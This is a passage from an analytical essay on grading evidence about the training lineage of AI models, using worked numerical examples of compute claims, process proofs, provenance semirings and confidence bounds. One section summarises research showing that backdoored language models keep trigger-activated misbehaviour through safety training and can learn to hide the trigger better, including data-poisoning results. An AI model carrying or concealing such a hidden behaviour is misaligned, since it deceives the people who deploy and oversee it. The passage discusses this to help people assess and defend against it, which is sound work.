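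No evidence about the later stages can rule this out. Even if company A replaced its attestation and its audit finding with flawless process proofs, the 5.3 percent in the first row would stay the same. In this example, the stage with the weakest evidence is also the one where a small error does the most damage. If company A had instead proved its pretraining and claimed its preference tuning, the weakest-link rule would give the lineage the same grade, but the claim would be much safer because company A would have to have hidden 24 times its declared tuning.

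Smaller errors can also add up. If the true pretraining figure were 3 percent above the declared one and the true figure for continued pretraining 42 percent above, neither error alone would push the total over the threshold. Together they would leave 4.8×10²³ operations undeclared, slightly more than the margin. A reader who checks each stage only against its own entry in the table would miss this. The safe method is to find an upper limit for each stage and add the limits.

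Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues build this addition into their design. The trainer commits to a maximum, F_max, before training. The proof for each step then updates a running total and checks it:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

In a mixed lineage, company B could run such a counter for its fine-tuning, starting from the 9.52×10²⁴ operations that company A declared. The proof would show that company B added its own operations correctly, but the total would still be wrong if company A's figure was wrong.

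How much company A's word matters also depends on the threshold. A United States executive order, revoked in 2025, set one at 10²⁶ operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that it relied on developers' own reports, as the European rule does. Company A could be hiding a breach of that threshold only if its true pretraining figure were about 11 times the declared one. Many readers would accept a signed statement as evidence against an error of that size, but not against one of 5.3 percent.

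### Whether anything can be verified if pretraining cannot

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that "if pre-training is not verifiable, nothing downstream is". They call pretraining the root of trust for every model derived from it. They designed a proof for pretraining first partly for this reason, and also because pretraining has a relatively simple architecture and accounts for a large share of the computation.

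Taken literally, the statement is too strong, because a later stage can be verified even when earlier ones are not. The paper's own survey of earlier work includes systems that prove what a committed set of weights produces on a given input, without any evidence about training. It also includes VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning steps on models whose pretraining nobody proved. The statement is right about target claims that depend on pretraining, such as those about total computation or the absence of D.

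SLSA takes nearly the opposite approach to software builds. Its levels are not transitive, so a program can reach a high level even if its dependencies have low ones. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a transitive rule would force producers to start at the beginning of the supply chain, with the least risky component, and would block progress further along until they had finished. Separate ratings let everyone work in parallel and begin where the risk is greatest. SLSA's designers say they learned this from deploying other security controls across Google.

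In one respect, the case for separate ratings is even stronger for models than for software. Software producers can often rebuild an old component from its source, but a base model trained without preparation for a process proof will probably never have one. Under a transitive rule, every model derived from it would permanently remain at "developer claim". Company B could do nothing to raise its grade, so it would have little reason to prove its fine-tuning.

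SLSA's view of risk applies less well here. The earliest component may be the least risky in a software supply chain, but company A's pretraining accounts for 94.5 percent of the computation and is where a breach of the threshold is most likely. If regulators followed SLSA's advice to begin with the greatest risk, they would begin with pretraining, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do. That order might change, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is becoming more important to the abilities of frontier models. If its share of the computation grows, a proof of pretraining will cover less of the total.

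The two positions can be reconciled because SLSA's separate ratings are meant to be combined later to describe a whole supply chain. For a training record, this means grading each stage on its own evidence and then combining only the grades that a target claim needs. SLSA already takes a similar approach when a company runs software builds on its own machines. The requirements apply to the company's machine alone if it produces the record of the build, and also to the platform that assigned the job if both contribute to the record.

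### Defects that survive later training

Pretraining matters for another reason, even when a target claim mentions only the last stage. A reader who learns that the last stage trained on a good safety data set will probably conclude that the model behaves safely. That conclusion depends on whether later training removes whatever was wrong with the base model.

Later safety training may not remove a defect introduced at an earlier stage. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared in the prompt, then gave them standard safety training. The hidden behaviour often survived, most persistently in the largest models. Training the models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour could also teach them to recognise the cue more precisely, which made the defect harder to find.

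That defect was added after pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested defects planted in the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. When 0.1 percent of the data was altered, three of the four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect after the models were trained to follow instructions and preferences.

These results show that defects can persist, but not how often ordinary mistakes in pretraining data do. One of the four attacks in the second study failed to persist, and neither study tested a model as large as company A's. Still, the results show that using safety data in the last stage doesn't guarantee a safe model. Company B's fine-tuning can counteract a defect in W₃ but cannot erase it, because the adapter leaves W₃ frozen. Anyone who removes the adapter gets the original behaviour back.

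An outcome proof helps only if the test would reveal the defect. A model with a defect triggered by a hidden cue could pass a thousand test prompts that don't contain the cue, and the proof of its score would still be valid.

### Minimum along a path, maximum over alternatives

The five target claims sometimes need several pieces of evidence together and sometimes need only one of several. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives a general method for tracking both cases in databases. The method attaches a symbol to each row and calculates an expression that shows how each query answer depends on the rows, with · between rows used jointly and + between alternatives.

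*The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) gives an example with two zoologists' notes. Sue notes that cats eat mice (p) and rats (q). Val notes that there are grey mice (r), red mice (s) and grey rats (t). The expression for "cats eat something grey" is p·r + q·t, because either the mice or the rats would establish it. The expression for "cats eat something red" is only p·s.

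To apply the weakest-link rule, a reader replaces · with the minimum and + with the maximum. If p and q have a score of 0.9, r has 0.6, s has 0.1 and t has 0.8, the results are:

grey: max(min(0.9, 0.6), min(0.9, 0.8)) = 0.8

red: min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1

The grey answer is better supported than its weakest note, because the route through the rats doesn't use the doubtful note about grey mice. Tannen also shows a version that multiplies the scores along a route, which gives 0.72 and 0.09.

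In the training example, let c, h, a and p stand for the claim, attestation, audit finding and proof that support the four operation counts. Suppose an auditor also establishes that all the chips company A owned or rented could have performed at most 9.9×10²⁴ operations before it finished W₃. Call this finding d. Company B's 10²¹ operations would bring the limit to 9.901×10²⁴, still below the threshold. The target claim therefore has the expression

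p·(c·h·a + d)

Suppose the hospital grades evidence from 0, for no support, to 10, for complete acceptance, and chooses c = 3, h = 6, a = 7, p = 9 and d = 7. Without d, the claim gets the lowest of the four grades, which is 3. With it, the grade is

min(9, max(min(3, 6, 7), 7)) = 7

Neither a better attestation nor a better proof from company B would raise this grade on its own. Raising it to 8 would require either better evidence about company A's chips or improvements to the claim, the attestation and the audit finding together.

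This calculation needs more than a plain list of evidence, because the list would be identical if the claim needed all five pieces, but the grade would be 3. Green and colleagues describe two answers that both use rows r and s, though one can be obtained from r alone and the other from s alone. If a reader trusts r at 9 and s at 2, the answers get 9 and 2 respectively. Tannen compares tracking only which items are used together to keeping a log, and considers it essential to track alternatives too.

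The same expression can also produce the operation limit. The reader now adds along each route and takes the smallest total, which gives 9.521×10²⁴. This figure comes from the route through company A's claim, so it should be reported with that route's grade of 3, not 7. The route with a grade of 7 supports only the limit of 9.901×10²⁴. A record should keep each route's figure and grade together.

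### Conditions for the calculation

The method requires a *commutative semiring*. Its two operations, addition and multiplication, give the same result however the inputs are ordered or grouped, and a·(b + c) equals a·b + a·c. It also has a value 0 that cancels any route containing it and a value 1 that leaves a route unchanged. Green and colleagues prove that a set of standard rules for rewriting database queries holds exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring. Minimum and maximum on an ordered scale meet these conditions, with the lowest grade as 0 and the highest as 1.

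Readers of training records won't agree on one scale, so they should keep the expression in letters and substitute their own grades at the end. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (Grädel and Tannen, 2017) likewise recommends calculating in as general a form as is practical and specialising later.

Statements about what did not happen, such as "No stage used D", need extra care because the original method covers only queries without negation. In 2017 Tannen still described the tracking of negative information as unclear. Grädel and Tannen solve this by giving each fact and its negation separate values. "No stage used D" becomes "stage 1 did not use D, and stage 2 did not use D", and so on, with evidence for each part. If "stage 1 used D" and "stage 1 did not use D" both have the value 0, the record supports neither statement. A reader should not treat the lack of evidence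 that company A used D as evidence that it didn't.

The list of stages must also be complete. In their system, "every stage" means the product over the listed stages, so an unlisted stage cannot lower the grade. A record with no stages would get the highest grade, because a product with no factors equals 1. Company A declined to say whether it ran other stages, so the route through the separate counts needs another factor, k, for the completeness of the record. If the hospital sets k at 1 out of 10, that route falls from 3 to 1. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar device for unfinished assurance cases, an unsupported claim that stands for "something missing here". The evidence about chips doesn't need k, because it limits all of company A's computation, recorded or not.

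Minimum and maximum also ignore repetition. A chain of fifty stages graded 7 gets a 7, and so does a claim with two audits graded 7. The chain's grade is probably too high, because each stage is another chance for something to go wrong, and the audited claim's grade may be too low. SLSA notes that two or more independent build platforms that reproduce the same output can together be more trustworthy than any one of them. They have to be truly independent, though, because one attack can compromise them all if they run the same flawed software. Taking the maximum gives no credit for agreement, which is the cautious choice when nobody knows how independent the sources are.

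### Certificates that use the lowest grade

Some certification schemes already apply the weakest-link rule. The best known may be FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that encrypt data and protect keys. Laboratories rate separate areas of a module's design from level 1 to level 4. The overall rating is the lowest of these ratings, according to *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents* from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the scheme with Canada. The module must also meet every requirement in the areas that have no levels.

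The vendor's certificate lists the area ratings beside the overall rating, and NIST warns that one area's rating may matter more to a buyer than the overall one. For example, a module might have level 4 for physical security but level 2 overall because other areas rated lower. A bank choosing a module for an unattended cash machine may care most about the physical security rating, while a company that keeps its modules in a guarded building may hardly need it.

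FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), replaced this standard. It keeps the four levels and takes its detailed requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. It also cautions that meeting the standard does not guarantee that a module is secure, and makes the operator responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Taking the minimum rating works better for a cryptographic module than for a lineage. The standard fixes the list of areas, so a vendor cannot improve the overall rating by leaving out a weak area. All areas are also rated on the same four levels, each with its own requirements, and an attacker who can exploit any area will choose the weakest. A training record has no fixed list of stages and no common scale, and many target claims don't depend on every stage. In the example, the overall minimum would be "developer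 claim" whether the buyer wanted to know about total computation or a test score.

A certificate tied to a target claim would avoid this if it took the minimum only over evidence that the claim needs and listed the individual grades beside that minimum. It should also give credit for alternative evidence. Uptime Institute's *Tier Standard* offers a precedent, dividing data centres into four Tiers by how much redundancy they have in their equipment and distribution paths. A site with a second power path can keep running when the first fails. Similarly, the auditor's limit on company A's chips would still support the operation claim even if company A's statement about pretraining were false.

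## Calculating confidence along a chain

Taking the lowest grade ignores how many stages a chain has. Probabilities can account for this, but a reader first has to estimate the *doubt* about each stage, which is the probability that the statement about the stage is false.

The calculation is for target claims that need every stage to be as described, such as "no stage used data set D". Suppose the hospital wants to rely on this claim. For each stage, it asks how likely it is that anything between the input checkpoint and the output checkpoint used D. If company A hid a step inside pretraining, that possibility belongs to the doubt about pretraining. The hospital settles on these invented figures:

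| Stage | Evidence that the stage did not use D | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developer claim | 0.10 |
| Continued pretraining | Hardware attestation | 0.03 |
| Preference tuning | Audit finding | 0.05 |
| Adapter fine-tuning | Process proof, extended to cover D | 0.001 |

The last figure is almost entirely doubt about the circuit and its verifier.

### The highest and lowest possible values

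Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely accounts of what happened. The statement about pretraining is false in 100 of them, the one about continued pretraining in 30, the one about preference tuning in 50 and the one about fine-tuning in 1. The target claim is true only in the accounts where all four statements are true. The number of such accounts depends on how often the statements are false in the same account.

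If no account contains two false statements, 181 accounts are bad and 819 are left. If the 30, the 50 and the 1 all fall among the 100 in which pretraining used D, only 100 are bad and 900 are left. No arrangement can leave fewer than 819 or more than 900. Writing dᵢ for the doubt about stage i, the general rule is

max(0, 1 − (d₁ + … + dₙ)) ≤ P(T) ≤ 1 − max(d₁, …, dₙ)

These limits are called the *Fréchet bounds*. The lower bound holds because T fails only if at least one stage statement is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate doubts, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. The upper bound follows from the same argument as the weakest-link rule.

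The weakest-link rule gives 0.90 here, which is the upper bound on the confidence the hospital could reasonably have. That figure is correct only if every account with a false statement about a later stage also has a false one about pretraining, so a reader who treats it as an estimate is assuming the most favourable overlap possible. In a chain of fifty stages with a doubt of 0.02 each, the rule would give 0.98, although the lower bound is zero.

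*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls the calculation behind the lower bound the *sum of doubts*. This calculation needs no assumption about how the stages are related.

### The product rule and the junctions

If the four statements are independent, so that learning that one is false would not change the probability of the others, the reader can multiply:

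P(T) = (1 − d₁) × … × (1 − dₙ)

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.829

This is only 0.01 above the lower bound, because independent statements that are each unlikely to be false are rarely false together. For example, the chance that the statements about pretraining and preference tuning are both false is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005. For the fifty-stage chain, the product rule gives 0.36, which is far from both bounds.

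The claim also depends on the three junctions holding. If one fails, the deployed model may have a history that none of the labels describes. If the hospital assigns each junction a doubt of 0.01, the lower bound falls by 0.03. The table also shows what the hospital would gain from better evidence for two of the stages.

| Case | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, junctions ignored | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.900 |
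| Four stages and three junctions | 0.789 | 0.804 | 0.900 |
| The same, with the doubt about pretraining halved | 0.839 | 0.849 | 0.950 |
| The same, with no doubt at all about the proved stage | 0.790 | 0.805 | 0.900 |

Halving the doubt about pretraining raises the lower bound by 0.05. Removing all doubt about the proved stage raises it by only 0.001, so a perfect circuit would barely help the hospital.

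The upper bound is a poor measure of improvements. It would stay at 0.90 if company A replaced its attestation and its audit with flawless proofs, even though the lower bound would rise by 0.08. The junctions affect the upper bound only if one of them is the weakest point in the chain.

A doubt of 0.01 is probably too low for the junction at W₃, where the only evidence that c_in commits to the right file is company B's statement. If the hospital doubted that statement as much as it doubts company A's, the lower bound would be 0.699.

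### One developer and one chip vendor

The stages in the example are not independent, because company A had a hand in three of them. It made the pretraining claim, ran the attested stage in its own data centre and kept the logs that the auditor sampled. Suppose that 0.02 of the doubt about each of these stages is the chance that company A used D throughout and hid it. The sum of doubts counts this possibility three times. Counting it once gives

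0.02 + 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.001 = 0.141

and the lower bound for the four stages rises from 0.819 to 0.859. It may seem odd that a possible plot by company A makes the chain more credible. But the doubt about each stage is the same as before. The hospital has only recognised that some of its doubts would come true together, which leaves more cases where none of them does.

The product rule can also handle dependence if the hospital judges each stage on the assumption that the earlier statements are true:

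P(T) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × P(S₃ given S₁ and S₂) × …

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the product is then exact. If the pretraining statement is true, company A did not use D throughout, so the doubts about the next two stages drop to about 0.01 and 0.03. The result is 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.999, or about 0.863.

A shared chip vendor can matter even more. If company A's continued pretraining ran in 90 sessions, each producing an attestation report with a doubt of 0.03, the product rule gives a confidence of 0.06 and the sum of doubts gives zero. But if almost all of that doubt is about whether somebody extracted the vendor's signing keys, the reports are either all reliable or all unreliable, and the right figure is close to the weakest-link value of 0.97. The hospital was therefore right to assign one doubt to the whole stage instead of adding up a doubt for each session.

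Dependence can also lower the figure. Suppose D improves a model the first time it is used but adds little the second time. A company that used D in pretraining would have little reason to use it again in preference tuning, so the two failures would rarely occur together. The true probability would be lower than the product, but never lower than the sum-of-doubts bound.

A larger danger is that the reader leaves out the shared cause altogether. Someone who assesses each label separately might consider only outside intruders and set the doubt about the attestation at 0.03. If there is also a 0.05 chance that company A forged the reports, the doubt could be as high as 0.08. No formula for combining doubts can correct that underestimate.

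### Two kinds of evidence for one stage

A second piece of evidence for the same stage can reduce the doubt about it. Suppose an auditor searches company A's storage and delivery records for D and finds nothing, and that this finding alone would leave the hospital with a doubt of 0.20. If the developer claim and the audit go wrong for unrelated reasons, both are wrong with probability 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.02. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the *product of doubts*. Reducing the stage's doubt from 0.10 to 0.02 would raise the lower bound for the whole chain, junctions included, from 0.789 to 0.869.

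The gain disappears if the auditor only looked through company A's own list of files. Whenever company A lied about D, it would also have left D off the list. The audit would then be wrong whenever the claim is wrong, and the doubt would stay at 0.10. In general, the chance that both pieces of evidence fail can be anything up to the smaller of the two doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the smaller doubt as a cautious value when nobody can justify treating the two pieces of evidence as independent.

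Shared causes of failure therefore strengthen a chain but weaken corroboration. If the doubt about each stage stays the same, a chain is more likely to hold when failures coincide, because there are fewer separate ways for it to break. A second source helps only when it is right in the cases where the first is wrong. A second attestation from the same vendor's chips adds little if the worry is a leaked key, and a second proof from the same circuit library adds little if the worry is a missing constraint. An electricity bill would support company A's operation count better than a second signed statement, because the power company has no obvious reason to help with a lie.

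The product of doubts can also be too optimistic when much of the reader's confidence was there before any evidence arrived. Suppose the hospital starts with a probability of 0.8 that pretraining did not use D, because few developers have any use for it. That is odds of 4 to 1. Company A's claim raises the probability to 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, so it has multiplied the odds by 2.25. An independent audit of equal strength multiplies them by 2.25 again:

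4 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 20.25

Odds of 20.25 to 1 leave a doubt of about 0.047. Multiplying the two doubts of 0.10 would have given 0.01, which is too low because each doubt already includes the hospital's original belief and the product counts it twice.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow separately for doubt about independence. In their example, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated code analysis gives 90 percent. Multiplying the doubts of 5 and 10 percent gives 0.5 percent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. They then multiply this by 90 percent, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5 percent.

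That is lower than either method gives alone, which seems too harsh. Even if the two methods had all the same blind spots, the testing would still justify 95 percent confidence. Giving that case a 10 percent chance makes the combined confidence 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 percent.

### Nine counterexamples and a reply

Engineers have argued for years about whether such calculations deserve any trust. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published techniques. For nine, they found an example where the technique gave an implausible answer. They found none for the other three, mostly because the original papers had no worked example they could reproduce and vary. Only two of the 12 came with any empirical support, one from an experiment with 31 students and the other from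 a survey of 21 safety experts.

One of their counterexamples concerns a system with 21 hazards. The technique gives each hazard a score for how well the evidence shows that engineers have dealt with it, and averages the scores. Twenty hazards have a formal proof and score 0.8, and the last has other evidence and scores 0.815:

(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so that its proof does not show what it was meant to. The score for that hazard drops to 0.05:

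(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

One hazard now has almost no support, yet the total has hardly changed and the technique still accepts the system. The same could happen with a training record if a proof came from a faulty circuit. The hospital's average confidence in the four stages is 0.955, but confidence in a claim that needs every stage can't exceed the upper bound of 0.90. If the hospital's confidence in the proved stage fell to 0.05, the upper bound would also fall to 0.05, but the average would still be 0.72.

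Graydon and Holloway also object that multiplying confidences turns small doubts about twenty hazards into a large doubt about the system. This objection is weaker, because twenty separate doubts of 0.02 could add up to 0.40. If that seems far too high, either the individual doubts were too high or they overlap, and the reader should find out which.

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025. In their method, reviewers first look for objections and check that the argument is logically sound, and they calculate confidence only if it passes. Reviewers would reject the claim about the hazard with the faulty proof, so they would never reach the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend the sum of doubts or the plain product for general use, since both give very low figures for large arguments. They recommend choosing a formula based on how the parts of the argument support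 the conclusion.

For three sub-claims with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the combined confidence ranges from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the formula.

| Formula | Result | Where it would fit in a training record |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.55 | Every stage must hold, and nobody knows how the doubts are related |
| Product | 0.612 | Every stage must hold, and the doubts are independent |
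| Average | 0.85 | Exactly one of three equally likely cases applies |
| Largest single value | 0.90 | Three pieces of evidence for one stage that may share every weakness |
| Product of doubts | 0.997 | Three independent pieces of evidence for one stage |

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a weighted average when an argument divides the possible problems into separate groups, such as one for each hazard. That suits a case where the hospital knows that one of two data centres ran a stage but not which. In a chain, all four stages took place and D could have entered at any of them, so the two older formulas are still the right ones. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves keep the product for steps that build on one another.

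The reply is persuasive about the faulty proof but less so about training records in general. A strict reviewer might refuse to accept company A's pretraining statement on the company's word alone. The method would then produce no figure for the example, or for most real lineages.

They also dismiss as "contrived" the complaint that dividing one item into several changes the average. Two items at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent, but splitting the first into ten items at 95 percent raises the average to 90.9 percent. They answer that people divide arguments along natural lines and that confidence in the smaller pieces would change too. A developer that decides how many stages to list may have a reason to divide the record less naturally. The reply shows how the method avoids the known counterexamples, but it does not test whether people who use the method reach accurate figures.

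### A safety case for a frontier model

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the two older formulas to part of an argument that a model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. This part claims that the developer could spot a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on three sub-claims: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five more days, and the model would be offline within another day.

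Using illustrative probabilities, they put their confidence in the three sub-claims at 48, 81 and 56 percent. The product rule gave about 20 percent confidence in the whole claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero. The fragment had seven components, counting the conditions under which each step is valid, so 95 percent confidence overall would require about 99.3 percent in each. They thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve, and the fragment was only a small part of a full safety case.

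The hospital's chain also has seven components (four stages and three junctions), so by the same arithmetic, 95 percent confidence requires an average doubt of no more than about 0.007 per component. Only the proved stage has a doubt that low, and the doubt about pretraining alone is twice the total the hospital could allow.

The sum of the doubts about each claim is an upper bound on the doubt about the whole chain, however the claims depend on one another. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that the sum assumes the claims are independent. The bound is exact if and only if no two of the claims can be false together, which is different from independence.

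A more thorough argument tends to get a lower confidence figure, since each added claim brings some doubt. A developer that listed 90 sessions could look worse than one that listed a single vague stage. The reader can avoid this by first deciding how much doubt to assign to the whole stage, then dividing it among the sessions.

To make the starting probabilities less subjective, they suggest asking several language models to act as an expert panel. Others could then repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. But Graydon and Holloway had warned that a method can be repeatable without being accurate, as it would be if it always gave medium confidence.

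### What practitioners think of the numbers

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, in fields such as cars, aircraft and defence. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, one had a positive opinion, two had no opinion and three gave unclear answers. All 19 had relied on some form of review by colleagues or independent reviewers.

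Some critics said "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust calculations elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too. Others doubted that experts could turn their judgement into reliable inputs. One asked how a company would defend a figure of 86 percent to a regulator.

The interviews are better evidence about why engineers avoid these methods than about whether the methods work. Only two of the 19 interviewees had used one on a real system, and none of the 13 critics was known to have done so. The one supporter had used one and found that experts gave more useful answers when they could react to a starting figure. The researchers also recruited people through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

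In *Certus*, two of the same researchers, Diemert and Weber (2025), later proposed replacing the numbers with words. They ask why a confidence of 0.93 should be acceptable and 0.92 not. In their language for writing assessments, a user rates a claim on a scale from "zero" to "certain". Each word covers a range with blurred edges, so "high" might fully cover 0.6 to 0.8 and partly cover the values on either side. The user also writes the rules for combining ratings, and anyone can inspect those rules.

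Words are easier to agree on, but users still have to choose the right rule for combining them. The language has a built-in rule that averages ratings, so a stage rated "certain" and a stage rated "zero" would give "medium", even though a claim that needs both stages should get "zero". A user could write a rule that takes the lowest rating instead, but that is the weakest-link rule and has the same faults.

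### Decisions that the bounds can settle

The bounds are most useful when a reader has a required level of confidence in mind. With junctions included, the hospital's figures give a range from 0.789 to 0.90. The lineage would therefore pass if the hospital needed 0.75 and fail if it needed 0.95, however the stages are related.

If the hospital needs a confidence of 0.80, whether the chain meets it depends on how the doubts overlap, so shared causes are worth studying. Counting the possible deception by company A only once raises the lower bound to 0.829, which is enough.

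Two readers can also use the figures to find where they disagree. Suppose the hospital's lawyer arrives at a lower bound of 0.60 and its chief engineer at 0.85. Comparing their doubts stage by stage might show that they agree about the circuit, the chips and the auditor, and differ only about company A's honesty. They can then discuss that instead of arguing about whether the model is "well documented". The comparison also helps them choose where to gather more evidence.

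The third decimal place means nothing when the inputs are guesses. A more honest method is to give each doubt a range and carry the ranges through. The hospital might say:

| Item | Lowest reasonable doubt | Highest reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Preference tuning | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Adapter fine-tuning | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Each of three junctions | 0.005 | 0.03 |

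The highest doubts add up to 0.60, so the lower bound is 0.40. The lowest doubt about pretraining is 0.05, so the upper bound is 0.95. This range is far wider than the gap of 0.015 between the product and the sum of doubts, so the hospital should work on the inputs before the formula. A regulator that required 0.99 could still reject the lineage on these figures, because no values within the ranges would raise the confidence above 0.95.

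## How partial proofs can mislead

Every field in the record can be accurate and the hospital can still come away too confident, especially when one stage is labelled "proved". Company B's process proof could mislead it in four ways. The hospital might extend "proved" from the stage to the whole model, mistake a correct computation for a safe one, or count stages without asking how large they are. Company B might also have chosen to prove only what was easy to prove or made it look good.

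### From one stage to the whole model

Suppose company B advertises W₄ as "a medical model with a zero-knowledge proof of training". The phrase is defensible because the proof exists and concerns training, but many buyers would assume the proof covers all the training behind the model. It leaves out company A's three stages, and its connection to company A's model rests only on company B's claim.

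The word "proved" describes statements, so it has no definite meaning when applied to a model, and readers supply their own. "Company B has proved how it fine-tuned a base model" is nearly as short as the advertisement and much harder to misread.

Trust in one part of a product can spread to the rest. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed previews of news articles to 6,114 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway. Some previews came with content credentials, which are signed records of a photograph's origin and edits, in a format from the industry group C2PA. The credentials covered only the photograph, but they also raised people's trust in the news outlet. That extra trust may have been deserved, because the experiment used no AI-generated pictures. The study doesn't show whether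 credentials on a genuine photograph would also raise trust in an outlet that misleads its readers.

### A correct computation on bad data

Some of the patients' notes that company B used might list the wrong doses. Its proof would still pass, because the declared procedure did turn those notes and the input weights into W₄. The proof would establish that the model had learned from the wrong doses, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the data were good.

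Some promotional material and public statements have similarly overstated what content credentials can do. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the only security claims in the C2PA specifications are that software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. C2PA did not design the system to determine whether content is authentic.

People make this mistake even without encouragement from promoters. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether the claims in news posts were true. Some posts had photographs and others had AI-generated images, and both kinds appeared with true and false claims. One group saw no labels. Two groups saw images labeled "AI-Generated", and for one of those groups some of the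 labels were wrong.

The label indicates how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. The groups that saw labels still treated it as a sign of falsehood. They rejected more of the claims with AI images, both false and true. They also believed more of the false claims that came with photographs, most of which had no label. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a standard measure of discrimination, compared with 0.47 for the group without labels.

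A buyer who takes a process proof to mean that the training was good makes the same kind of error. Outcome proofs carry a similar risk, because a buyer may take a proved score on medical text as proof that the model's medical advice is safe.

### One stage in four, one operation in 9,500

Company B could also truthfully say that one of the model's four training stages has a proof. That stage contains only about one in 9,500 of the training operations, but a reader could take the statement to mean that a quarter of the training is proved.

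The count also depends on how company B divides its work. If it recorded its fine-tuning as 97 short stages, each with its own proof, the record would list 100 stages, 97 of them proved. The training and the strength of the evidence would be the same as before.

Weighting stages by their operations solves this problem for claims about total computation, but not for other claims. If the hospital wants to know whether patients consented to the use of their notes, the smallest stage matters most, because that is where company B used them. Company A's preference tuning accounts for only 0.2 percent of the operations, but it may influence how the model answers a dangerous request more than pretraining does. Any percentage should therefore come with the target claim it is meant to support.

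### Proving only what is cheap or flattering

Company B had an innocent reason to prove only its fine-tuning, which was the only stage it ran. A developer that controls every stage can choose which ones to prove. It could pretrain on questionable data, offer only an unsupported claim about that stage, and then prove a clean fine-tuning run. Rewarding the number of proofs could even encourage developers to move questionable data into the stages that nobody expects them to prove.

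Outcome proofs make selection easier still. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing any given safety test. If its developer runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least five passes is better than 99 percent. The developer can then publish proofs of five passes, and the record will look excellent. If an auditor chose five tests in advance, the model would have only a 3 percent chance of passing them all. All five published proofs would be valid, so checking them would not reveal the other 15 results. The protocol by Liang and colleagues prevents this selection if the auditor, who picks the test sequences, also reports every result.

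### When silence is bad news

Economists have an argument that selective disclosure should fail. Suppose five developers know what share of their pretraining data they used without a licence: 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Each can prove its figure at no cost, and none can prove a false one. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, 20 percent. The developers at 0 and 10 percent look better if they prove their figures, so they do. The average among the silent developers is now 30 percent, so the developer at 20 percent proves its figure too. That raises the average to 35 percent, and the developer at 30 percent does the same. Only the developer at 40 percent stays silent, and buyers can infer its figure from its silence.

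This process is called unravelling. If it worked perfectly, buyers could assume the worst about any unproved stage. But it depends on every honest developer being able to get proofs cheaply, and on buyers drawing the right conclusion when a proof is missing.

Cost alone can stop it. Suppose a model's value to buyers could be anywhere from nothing to $100 million, depending on its history, with every value equally likely. Proving the history costs C. If developers with models worth more than v prove their histories, the silent models are worth v/2 on average, and buyers will pay that much for them. A developer whose model is worth exactly v gains nothing from a proof when

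v − C = v/2, so v = 2C

If a proof costs $10 million, developers with models worth less than $20 million stay silent, including some with fairly respectable histories. At $50 million or more, nobody gains from a proof, so buyers learn nothing from a developer's silence.

Many honest developers couldn't prove how they pretrained their models, because they didn't save what a proof requires. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers used data set D in pretraining, and that every honest developer who can prove their pretraining does so.

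| Share of the 80 honest developers able to prove it | Silent honest developers | Silent developers that used D | Chance that a silent developer used D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 20 | 100 percent |
| 90 percent | 8 | 20 | 71 percent |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 33 percent |
| 10 percent | 72 | 20 | 22 percent |
| None | 80 | 20 | 20 percent |

For large pretraining runs, the last row is closest to the present situation, so the hospital should hardly hold the lack of a process proof against company A. The hospital still has only company A's word about that stage, but the same would be true if company A were honest.

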